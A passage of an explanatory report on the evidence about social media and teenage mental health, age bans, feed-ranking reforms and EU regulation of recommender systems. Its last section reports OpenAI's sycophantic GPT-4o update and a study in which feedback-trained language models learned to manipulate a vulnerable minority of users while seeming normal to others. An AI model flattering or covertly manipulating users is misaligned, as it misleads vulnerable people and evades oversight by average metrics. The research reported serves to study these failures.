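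The low numbers in the newer survey are evidence against the claim that most teenagers find these platforms miserable. They can't settle the debate about harm, though Techdirt's *The Kids Are (Mostly) Alright* (2026) argues that they should. Three per cent of ten million users would be 300,000 teenagers, and a person who sleeps badly may not know why she feels low. Faverio and colleagues themselves wrote that their survey was not meant to establish causes.

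### The case for a generational harm

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, made the best-known case for harm in *The Anxious Generation* (2024), building on work by the psychologist Jean Twenge. Haidt and Twenge point first to timing. In a large American government survey, the share of teenage girls who had a major depressive episode in the past year rose from about 12% in 2010 to 29% in 2021. In those years teenagers replaced basic phones with smartphones and moved much of their social life to platforms such as Instagram.

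Many other things changed in America after 2010, so evidence from other countries matters. Twenge, Haidt and colleagues (2021) found in an international survey of 15-year-olds that loneliness at school increased in 36 of 37 countries between 2012 and 2018. American school shootings or opioid deaths can't easily explain such a widespread increase. The 2008 financial crisis is also a poor explanation, because American depression rates kept climbing while unemployment fell.

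Haidt and Twenge also think that averages hide the people most at risk. They estimate the correlation between social media use and poor mental health at about 0.15 to 0.20 for girls, which is higher than the correlation for all teenagers and all types of technology. Haidt often cites a British study of 14-year-olds in which girls who used social media for five or more hours a day were about three times as likely to be depressed as girls who used none.

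Their most important argument is that social media can harm a whole group, including those who don't use it. If the rest of a class moves its social life onto Instagram, a girl who stays off it may be lonely as a result. A study comparing her with her classmates would find her no happier than them, and would miss the harm to all of them. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) found signs of such a group effect among American college students. On average, students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for a month while others kept it, but would have paid $28 to have everyone at their college, themselves included, give it up.

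### The case against

In 2019, the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of 355,358 teenagers in Britain and the United States. Researchers can analyse such data in thousands of defensible ways, so the pair ran a very large number of analyses and looked at the whole range of results. Digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, and its negative association with well-being was weaker than that of wearing glasses.

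Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, argued in a 2024 review of Haidt's book that many researchers had looked for large effects and found small, mixed or no associations. She thinks the causation often runs the other way, because young people who are already struggling use social media more, or differently. In support of her view, a Canadian study by Taylor Heffer and colleagues (2019) found that depressive symptoms among teenage girls predicted more social media use later, but social media use did not predict later symptoms. A larger American study by Jason Nagata and colleagues (2025), which followed 11,876 children from the age of 9 or 10, points in the opposite direction. When a child's use rose above its usual level, depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later, but symptoms did not predict later use.

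Critics also doubt the timing, noting that teenage suicide did not rise in every country that adopted smartphones. Adriana Corredor-Waldron and Janet Currie studied hospital records in New Jersey and found that new advice to screen girls for depression, followed by new rules for coding diagnoses, had probably exaggerated the rise in suicide-related visits. Their finding weakens the hospital evidence, but it does not explain why more teenagers reported depression and loneliness in surveys.

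Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, pooled 27 experiments in 2024 and found an average effect on mental health that he could not distinguish from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch replied that many of the experiments lasted a week or less, when people may just miss their phones, and that the longer ones gave more support to their case. The objection is sensible, but they raised it after seeing the results, and dividing a few dozen studies into groups can easily produce a pattern by chance.

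### How big is a small correlation?

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance explained, or how much of the difference between people could be predicted from their social media use. A correlation of 0.20 explains 4%. The 0.4% that Orben and Przybylski found corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06.

Even 4% can matter, though both percentages look negligible. Suppose 20% of girls have depression, and both use and symptoms follow a bell curve. With a correlation of 0.20, about 26% of fairly heavy users (one standard deviation above the average) would have depression, compared with 14% of fairly light users (one below). With a correlation of 0.06, the figures would be 22% and 18%.

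Part of this dispute is about which teenagers and which activities to count. Orben and Przybylski's figure covers boys and girls and includes television, while Haidt and Twenge's covers only girls and social media. Neither figure establishes causation. If depressed girls go online for company, the 26% and 14% figures could both be correct, and banning Instagram would not help.

Orben's later work also makes it harder to describe her as sceptical of all claims of harm. In 2022 she and her colleagues found that higher social media use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later among girls aged around 11 to 13 and boys aged around 14 to 15.

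### Reviews and trials of using less

In *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2023), a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the research and concluded that it did not show social media causing changes in adolescents' health across the population. The committee also described ways platforms could harm or help individual teenagers, and asked companies to give researchers better access to data.

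Newer reviews have not ended the disagreement. Cotton and Gleeson analysed 37 studies of people aged 10 to 24 and found only a very weak link between time on social media and symptoms of anxiety and depression (*Does time on social media make teens anxious and depressed?*, 2026). Laura Lemahieu and colleagues (2025) pooled ten studies of people who stopped using social media entirely, with 4,674 participants, and found no significant effect on mood or life satisfaction. Kaitlyn Burnell and colleagues (2025) pooled randomised trials of restricting use and found a small improvement in well-being. Cutting down may be easier to live with than stopping, which could explain some of the difference.

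A much-reported study from 2025 appears to show a larger effect than any of these, but it had no randomly assigned control group. Researchers at a Boston hospital invited 373 people aged 18 to 24 to take a week off social media. Among the 295 who agreed, symptoms of depression fell by about a quarter and those of anxiety by about a sixth. These participants chose to take the break and presumably hoped it would work. The Meta deactivation experiment of 2020 did have a randomly assigned control group, and its average effects were far smaller. In an exploratory analysis of that experiment, though, the benefit of leaving Instagram was mainly among women under 25, which is roughly what Haidt would predict.

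Nearly all these trials recruited adults, and the volunteers left while their friends stayed, so the trials can't test Haidt's argument about groups. Orben is helping to lead a trial in Bradford, in northern England, designed with this problem in mind. It limits social media for whole school year groups, so that friends cut down together.

### Time spent and what the feed shows

Most of this research measures hours of use, a measure that combines very different activities. Suppose an hour of messaging friends lowers a teenager's distress score by one point, and an hour of watching videos about extreme dieting raises it by one. If heavy users do equal amounts of both, their scores will match those of light users, and a study of screen time will find no effect, even though a change to the feed could help them.

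The best recent evidence on what teenagers see online comes from a 2025 survey of 32,102 students aged 11 to 18 in England, analysed in *Algorithmically driven exposure to online self-harm content* (Bear, Soneson and colleagues, 2026). It found that 34.5% had seen self-harm content online in the past month. According to the University of Oxford (2026), 72% of the students who had seen it had only come across it passively, 66.2% had seen it in algorithmically suggested feeds and 8% had searched for it.

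Pupils who had seen this material were lonelier and had poorer mental health, especially those who had searched for it. We can't tell from the survey whether the material made them worse or whether the software showed more of it to pupils who were already low. The test accounts on TikTok suggest the second is at least possible. The 66.2% figure doesn't measure amplification either, because teenagers spend much of their time in suggested feeds and will see most things there, good and bad. Still, these pupils mostly didn't ask for this material, so it is hard to blame their own choices.

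Estimates of exposure depend heavily on the question asked. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) found in *Children's perceptions of crime and online safety in England and Wales* that 4% of girls and 2% of boys aged 13 to 15 had seen "a lot" of content showing or encouraging self-harm in the past year. A pupil who saw one post last month would count in the Oxford figure but probably not in the ONS figure.

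Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to protect children from harmful content, and its child safety codes took effect in July 2025. Molly Rose Foundation's *Is the Online Safety Act reducing teens’ exposure to harmful content?* (2026) compares surveys from before and after. In the later survey, 34% of 13- to 17-year-olds had seen high-risk content about suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorders in the past week, almost the same share as before. Among girls, the figure was 47%. The foundation is a campaigning charity named after a 14-year-old who died in 2017 after seeing large amounts of such material, and it wants a stronger law.

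### Australia's ban

Australia has come closest to testing what happens when a whole generation leaves social media together. Since 10 December 2025, platforms including TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts. Companies that don't comply risk fines of up to A$54.6 million, according to *What can we learn from Australia’s social media ban for teens?* (Nowak, 2026). The law doesn't punish children or parents.

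Most under-16s did not leave social media after the ban. If they had, researchers could have compared them with slightly older teenagers. Someone who turned 16 the week before the ban kept her accounts, while someone born three months later would have lost hers for about three months. The two should otherwise be much alike.

| Study | Participants | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| University of Newcastle, Australia | 408 people aged 12 to 17, before the ban and three months after | More than 85% of under-16s still used restricted platforms |
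| eSafety, the Australian regulator | Children aged 10 to 15, in March 2026 | Most used social media as often as before |
| James Cook and Deakin universities | 136 people aged 14 and 15, in July 2026 | 105 had kept or created an account |

Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of participants in the Newcastle study had encountered some form of age check, and between 15% and 19% had used a fake account. Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds, stayed level among 12- and 13-year-olds and rose among those over 16. The eSafety study also found that parents knew less about their children's habits than before, according to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). If that continues, the ban could make some children less safe, because a child who is hiding an account may not tell anyone about a threatening message.

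The July survey suggests that enforcement had not improved much with time. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) reports that 57 of the survey's 136 participants had lost an account, but that daily use was similar to that of a different group surveyed in February 2024. Meta says it has removed more than 1.5 million accounts, according to The Irish Times' *One year on from Australia's social media ban* (2026). Daily use could stay similar despite these removals, since one teenager may have several accounts and can open another.

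These results show whether the ban is keeping teenagers off social media. They provide very little evidence about well-being, and studies of this size couldn't detect a change in it. If one teenager in ten stopped using social media and those who stopped each improved by 0.1 standard deviations, the average would rise by 0.01 standard deviations. Researchers would need about 157,000 teenagers in each of two groups to have a good chance of detecting that. The ban also hasn't yet tested Haidt's argument, because compliance is low and a girl who obeys the law still has most of her friends on social media. Finding no improvement would not refute him, and an improvement this early would probably have another cause.

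Jeff Hancock's Social Media Lab at Stanford is working with the Australian government on a longer evaluation. It may reveal more if enforcement tightens, but it would still measure the combined effect of losing accounts, messages and ranked feeds. AsiaOne reports that Australia has separately proposed letting users opt out of algorithmically recommended feeds, which would come closer to isolating the effect of ranking.

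### Laws in other countries

The poor early results have not deterred governments, and bans are popular. About eight in ten Australian adults support their country's ban, and 51% of all adults support it strongly (Clancy, 2026, *What Do Australians Think About Social Media Restrictions for Kids?*). Nearly six in ten American adults would support a ban for under-16s (Anderson, 2026, *Majority of Americans support banning social media for kids under 16*).

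France's National Assembly voted in January 2026 to ban under-15s from social media. In June, Xinhua listed France with Britain, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye among the countries advancing laws like Australia's. The British government has since said that its ban for under-16s will begin in 2027. The American states' settlement with Meta instead limits teenagers' hours and lets them keep their accounts.

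If these laws start at different times and set different age limits, researchers will be able to compare teenagers across countries, as they once compared colleges that got Facebook in different years. Those comparisons will work only if most teenagers in at least one country leave the platforms.

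## Lessons drawn for deploying recommender systems

An age limit can keep some teenagers off a platform, but it doesn't change the feed for everyone else. Former employees, researchers and regulators have proposed changes to how companies build and test the feed. Companies have tried several of these ideas, so there is some evidence about their benefits and drawbacks.

### Asking users about their feeds

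The most common proposal is to rank posts by something besides engagement. A platform can ask a small sample of users whether a post was worth their time, train software to predict the answer for everybody else, and add that prediction to the post's score.

In the earlier example, the pleasant post scored 0.075 and the provoking post scored 0.165 under X's 2026 weights. Suppose 60% of viewers would call the pleasant post worth their time and 20% would say the same of the provoking one. Adding the predicted answer to the score with a weight of 0.3 would raise the scores to 0.255 and 0.225, putting the pleasant post first.

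Cunningham and colleagues, a group that included people from several large platforms, reviewed the public evidence in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024). They concluded that ranking by engagement keeps users coming back, and that adding surveys and quality measures can keep even more of them. They also found that ranking changes seldom alter well-being or polarisation enough for an ordinary experiment to detect.

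Facebook found in 2020 that demoting posts users consider bad can reduce use in the short term. It had asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world" and trained software to demote the bad ones. The New York Times reported that the demotion worked, but people opened Facebook less often. The company adopted a weaker version that did not have this effect.

Surveys have their own biases. Most people ignore them, and those who answer may report the preferences they wish they had. A survey also measures what a reader thinks of a post, so it can miss harm to anyone else. For example, many people might have said that a tweet mocking Justine Sacco was worth their time, even though such tweets harmed her.

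### Control groups that last

The drop in visits that worried Facebook might not have lasted. In 2022 the company's analysts described a long test in which some people received fewer notifications. These users visited less at first, but the loss disappeared over the following months. A test of only a few weeks would have made the change look like a failure.

A company can see effects that build up slowly if it keeps a long-running control group, a random set of users who stay on an older or simpler version of the product. Twitter kept such a group on a chronological feed for years, and it produced the best evidence on political amplification. Ravi Iyer, a former Facebook manager now at the University of Southern California, wants companies to publish how their experiments affect users' experiences, because otherwise only the companies learn from them.

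Testing a safety measure against a control group means withholding it from some users, which is a serious matter. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) describes the death of Chase Nasca, an American boy who killed himself in February 2022, aged 16. TikTok had shown him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. According to an internal review reported by Bloomberg, he was in a control group of about 10% of users from whom TikTok had withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, though nobody can know whether those changes would have saved him.

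TikTok did not need such a large control group. On a platform with a billion users, one user in a thousand is a million people, enough to detect very small effects. Medical researchers stop a trial early when a treatment clearly works, and a platform could do the same when testing a safety measure. It could also keep children out of such control groups.

### Testing in each language and country

The UN mission on Myanmar recommended that platforms assess the human rights risks of their products before entering a new market, particularly one with ethnic or religious tensions. Facebook's record in Myanmar showed the need for this, because almost nobody at the company could read the Burmese posts it was distributing.

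A ranking update that is safe in English can be dangerous in other languages, because a formula that demotes hate speech has no effect where the software can't recognise it. The documents that Frances Haugen copied showed that Facebook at one point had no software to detect hate speech in Amharic or Oromo, Ethiopia's most widely spoken languages.

A company could cheaply check whether its demotions work by planting test examples. In 2022 the campaign group Global Witness used this method to test Facebook's review of advertisements, though not its ranking of posts. The group submitted eight advertisements in Burmese that called for violence against the Rohingya, and Facebook approved them all. Global Witness withdrew them before anyone could see them. A company could also pay local speakers to read what the new ranking puts at the top.

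Live tests carry their own risk, because a change can harm the first users and publishers exposed to it. In October 2017 Facebook moved publishers' posts out of the main feed in Slovakia, Serbia, Sri Lanka, Cambodia, Bolivia and Guatemala. The Slovak journalist Filip Struhárik calculated that the largest Slovak media pages quickly lost about three-quarters of their interactions. A Serbian editor, Stevan Dojčinović, complained in The New York Times that Facebook was experimenting on countries where independent media were already weak. Facebook ended the test in March 2018.

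### Slowing resharing

Haugen told the US Senate in 2021 that small obstacles to sharing had the advantage of not requiring anyone to decide which ideas were good. Her example was Twitter's new prompt asking people whether they wanted to read an article before retweeting it. Twitter said people opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt.

Before the 2020 US election, Twitter changed its retweet button to open a box inviting users to add a comment, hoping they would think about what they were sharing. Sharing fell by 20% overall, but 45% of the new comments were a single word, and Twitter restored the old button in December. The change worked as a way to slow sharing before an election, but it mostly failed to make people think.

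Limits on sharing slow true posts as well as false ones. WhatsApp's limits cut forwarding by a quarter without anyone reading the messages, which is their main appeal for an encrypted service. But they would also slow a flood warning. Facebook users whose feeds had no reshares knew less about the news.

### Community Notes

Aviv Ovadya, a technology researcher, proposed bridging-based ranking in 2022 as a replacement for ranking by engagement. Its largest use so far is in Community Notes, a system for adding corrections to posts, which Twitter (now X) began testing in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write notes and rate each other's as helpful or not. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

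Nobody tells the software which raters disagree. It infers this from their past ratings, using a formula that Wojcik and colleagues published in *Birdwatch* (2022):

predicted rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's slant)

The software looks for the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings. If one group likes a note and another dislikes it, the raters' positions and the note's slant can account for the pattern, so the note gets a low helpfulness score. A note needs a score of at least 0.40 in the basic version of the formula.

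Suppose 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning people rate two notes.

| | Left-leaning raters who found it helpful | Right-leaning raters who found it helpful | All raters | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 76 of 80 (95%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 78% | 0.275 |
| Note B | 56 of 80 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 70% | 0.45 |

A majority vote would favour Note A. The scores in the last column assume that the two sides' positions are +1 and −1, that there are no differences in generosity, and that the baseline is 0.25. Note A's ratings then average 0.525 across the two sides, plus or minus a slant of 0.425. Subtracting the baseline leaves a score of 0.275. Note B has no slant and scores 0.45, so X shows only Note B, despite the left's larger numbers.

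The notes that pass are usually accurate. In a 2024 study in the medical journal JAMA, researchers judged 97.5% of 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely correct. Delay is a bigger problem. Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, estimated that a note cut later reposts by 46%. Over a post's whole life the reduction was only about 12%, which implies that roughly three-quarters of the reposts usually came before the note. Chuai and colleagues (2024) found no clear fall in engagement with misleading tweets when Twitter introduced the system, and they also blamed delay.

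The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, examined 1.76 million notes written between 2021 and early 2025 and found that more than 90% had not reached the public. Many of those were presumably bad or unnecessary. But the Center for Countering Digital Hate examined 283 misleading posts about the 2024 US election that had accurate proposed notes, and found that X had not shown the notes on 74% of them. The system measures whether a correction persuades both sides, which is related to whether it is true but not the same. Agreement is hardest to reach on the most divisive subjects, so the system tends to fail there.

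In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would replace its professional fact-checkers in the United States with Community Notes, and Meta used X's published algorithm as a starting point. Under the old programme, Meta reduced the distribution of posts that fact-checkers rated false. It does not do this when a post on Facebook, Instagram or Threads receives a note, so the change affected what happens to a corrected post as well as who writes the correction. In September 2025 the company said contributors had written 15,000 notes and that it had published about 6% of them, or some 900 across three platforms with hundreds of millions of American users.

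Community Notes uses agreement to choose corrections, not to order the feed. Ordering a whole feed this way is harder, because the system has to find posts that both sides value among jokes, holiday photographs and news. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, the ranking closest to this idea did not by itself have a statistically clear effect on polarisation.

### Feeds that users set themselves

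Platforms can also avoid relying on engagement by letting people say what they want. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, participants chose how strongly their feed should promote or demote each of 19 personal values. If a user set caring to +1 and dominance to −1, a post about volunteers at a food bank would move up and a boast about humiliating a rival would move down.

The researchers then showed people two unlabeled versions of their own X feed and asked which one followed their chosen values. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, participants could tell the difference, though it was harder when they had adjusted several values at once. The new ranking put pairs of posts in the same order as X's ranking about 53% of the time, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

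The experiments did not test whether people who can recognise a feed would also prefer it after a month. A feed built around one person's values could also become an echo chamber, as Epstein warned and as the re-sorted timelines in Milli and colleagues' audit suggest. A designer could add a bridging score to the formula or reserve some space for other views, but users who asked for neither might object. A government could also use the same controls to promote obedience in everyone's feed, a danger the paper acknowledges.

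The larger practical difficulty is that few people use controls. Cunningham and colleagues found low usage across platforms, so the default setting decides what most people see. Controls can also have little effect. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, studied 22,722 YouTube users in 2022 and estimated that pressing "not interested" prevented only 11% of unwanted recommendations, while blocking a channel from recommendations prevented 43%.

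### What European law requires

The European Union has turned several of these proposals into legal duties. Its Digital Services Act sets extra rules for platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces them.

Article 34 requires a platform to assess each year whether its service creates "systemic risks", including risks to elections, fundamental rights, children and mental health. The platform must consider the design of its recommender system and differences between languages and regions, and must repeat the assessment before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on the risks. Article 35 requires it to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks it finds.

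Companies write these assessments themselves. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's report for 2025. TikTok says it uses "dispersion" models to avoid showing too many similar videos on themes that are allowed but may be harmful when repeated, but it doesn't say how much repetition it tolerates. As evidence that the remaining risk is only medium, TikTok cites the number of rule-breaking videos it removed. Dispersion applies to videos that break no rules, so that number doesn't show whether a sad teenager is still getting one sad video after another.

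Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires at least one version of each recommender system to work without profiling users from their personal data. TikTok's version shows videos that are popular locally and around the world. Companies can make the option tiresome to use. In October 2025, for example, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop resetting Dutch users' choice of a chronological feed, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom. The experiments on Facebook and X give little reason to expect such feeds to calm anyone's politics. The stronger argument for Article 38 is that people should be able to refuse a personalised feed whether or not it harms them.

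Since October 2025, Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act has allowed approved researchers to request private data from platforms to study systemic risks in the EU. This access puts privacy at risk, since a record of what someone watched can reveal an illness or a sexual orientation, so researchers have to show that they can keep the data secure. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, has argued for a similar law in the United States, because companies that share data voluntarily can stop doing so. The data they share can also be incomplete. In 2021 Facebook admitted that a large dataset it had given to academics left out about half of its American users, an error that an Italian researcher had noticed.

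In December 2025 the European Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X. It fined X for obstructing researchers' access to public data, using misleading verification badges and keeping a poor advertising archive, but not for how it ranks posts.

### The cases against TikTok and Meta

In 2026 the Commission turned to the feeds themselves. A preliminary finding is roughly like a charge, and the company can read the evidence and reply before the Commission decides.

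On 6 February, the EU found that TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay and personalised recommendations could put users into "autopilot mode". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, quotes TikTok's reply that this was "a categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform".

On 10 July the Commission reached similar conclusions about Facebook and Instagram. It told Meta to turn off autoplay and endless scrolling by default, add effective breaks and make its recommendations less dependent on engagement, according to NL Times' *“Addictive design”: Instagram & Facebook violating EU rules* (2026). It also said that users could easily dismiss Meta's time-management tools. The maximum fine, 6% of Meta's 2025 revenue, would be about $12 billion. Meta replied that the Commission had ignored its Teen Accounts, which let parents block Instagram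 at night and limit it to 15 minutes a day, as Chan (2026) reports in *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle design features it calls addictive*. This reply only partly addresses the Commission's complaint that parents need time and technical skill to use such controls.

The third case is the most relevant to amplification. On 6 November the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had failed to assess and reduce the "rabbit hole effect" of its For You feed, in which watching one kind of video brings more of the same. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* gives sadness, isolation and body image as examples of subjects that can become harmful when repeated. Officials told reporters that this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based ranking, and to their knowledge the first case of its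 kind anywhere.

According to Martin, investigators obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules. They found that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that selecting "not interested" stopped working after a while. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate".

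These conclusions match what test accounts had shown since 2022, and the Commission had documents that campaigners lacked. But the Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for them, so outside researchers can't repeat the tests. It is also easier to show that a feed repeats sad videos than to show that the repetition makes people ill. The DSA doesn't require proof of illness, because the legal duty is to assess a risk and reduce it.

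The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly say they want, to stop using viewing time as a signal and to test its algorithm regularly, according to The Brussels Times' *EU flags TikTok’s algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks* (2026). Viewing time is TikTok's most plentiful signal, because users like, share or comment on only about one video in 20. Without it, the feed would probably suit users less well. It might also rely more on comments and shares, which Edelson thinks favour more provocative material than viewing time does. The result would depend on whether TikTok replaced viewing time with users' explicit choices or with other kinds of engagement. A trial in one country would help to settle this.

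By early December the Commission had not announced a final decision in any of the three cases. The German digital rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie counts November's finding as the fifth against TikTok under the act and complains that none has yet had far-reaching consequences (*EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch*, 2026). The latest finding against Meta, on 3 December, concerned scam advertisements (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). In September the Commission proposed a KIDS Act, which would bar platforms from relying on engagement alone when recommending material to children.

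### The free-speech objection

Critics of the DSA argue that a government which can fine a company for promoting legal posts can put pressure on speech without banning any. In the November case, the Commission says it isn't asking TikTok to remove anything, but somebody still has to decide which subjects are risky, such as sadness and body image. A cautious company might bury every video about eating disorders, including those by people describing their recovery. The US government has taken up the objection, and in December 2025 it barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most closely associated with the act, and four European campaigners from entering the country, accusing them of promoting censorship of Americans.

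Demoting particular subjects is more open to this objection than remedies that don't depend on anyone's opinion of the posts. Those remedies include requiring every feed to have an off switch, requiring "not interested" to work, and limiting forwarding.

In the United States, the objection has a basis in the First Amendment. Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 to stop large platforms from suppressing political views, which many conservatives thought they were doing. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back to lower courts for a fuller analysis. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion said that a platform engages in expression when it applies its own standards to compile a feed from other people's posts, much as a newspaper editor does when choosing articles. It also said that a state may not interfere with that expression just to get a balance of views it prefers.

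But the court left open whether this protection covers feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behaviour, without regard to standards about content. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted that a company expresses anything when software simply gives people what it predicts they will like. If lower courts follow that reasoning, a feed ranked purely by engagement would have less protection than one designed to promote accurate or civil posts. Most feeds do some of both. In September 2025 a federal appeal court refused to block most of a California law that restricts personalised feeds for children, partly because whether a feed is protected would depend on the platform's algorithm.

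Winning the argument that ranking is their own speech may also expose companies to lawsuits, because Section 230 protects them only for what other people say. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another appeal court relied on *Moody* to allow a lawsuit by the mother of a ten-year-old girl who had died copying a "blackout challenge" that TikTok recommended to her. The court reasoned that if the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, Section 230 did not cover it. The appeal court in the Rohingya refugees' case took the opposite view in 2026.

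### AI assistants trained on approval

Some AI developers treat the history of social media as a warning about their own products. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that social media feeds are an example of misaligned AI because they identify people's short-term preferences very well but override their long-term ones.

Two months earlier his company had run into a similar problem. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users found it absurdly flattering. It had also begun to validate doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thought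 the new reward had weakened another that had limited flattery.

OpenAI's account of the launch resembles Facebook's records in some ways. Its automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and launched it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. It promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics look good. Facebook's staff had made a similar argument about reshares, and Zuckerberg had declined to make the change where it would reduce interactions.

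The concern about vulnerable minorities also applies to language models trained on user feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Carroll, who had modelled how recommenders might change users' preferences, and others trained language models on feedback from simulated users, 2% of whom would reward manipulative answers. The models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving normally with nearly everyone else, so an average satisfaction score would hardly have changed. Because the users were simulated, as in the earlier work, the experiment shows that such training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how common it is.

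The comparison with AI assistants fails for the social effects of social media, because a flattering answer goes to one person. Other people don't see it unless the user posts it, and politicians don't rewrite their speeches to suit the model. Most of the evidence about mobs, resharing and publishers' incentives therefore doesn't apply directly to a private chat. An assistant also writes its own answers, whereas a recommender chooses among things that people have posted, so the assistant's developer has more control over the result and less excuse for it. OpenAI could also restore the previous model within days, but X users who turned the algorithm off still followed the accounts it had led them to.

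The episode is also relevant to the Commission's advice to TikTok. Users who give a thumbs-up are stating explicitly what they want, which is the kind of signal that critics of engagement-based ranking want feeds to use. Training on that signal still produced a model that gave people the answers they wanted to hear.
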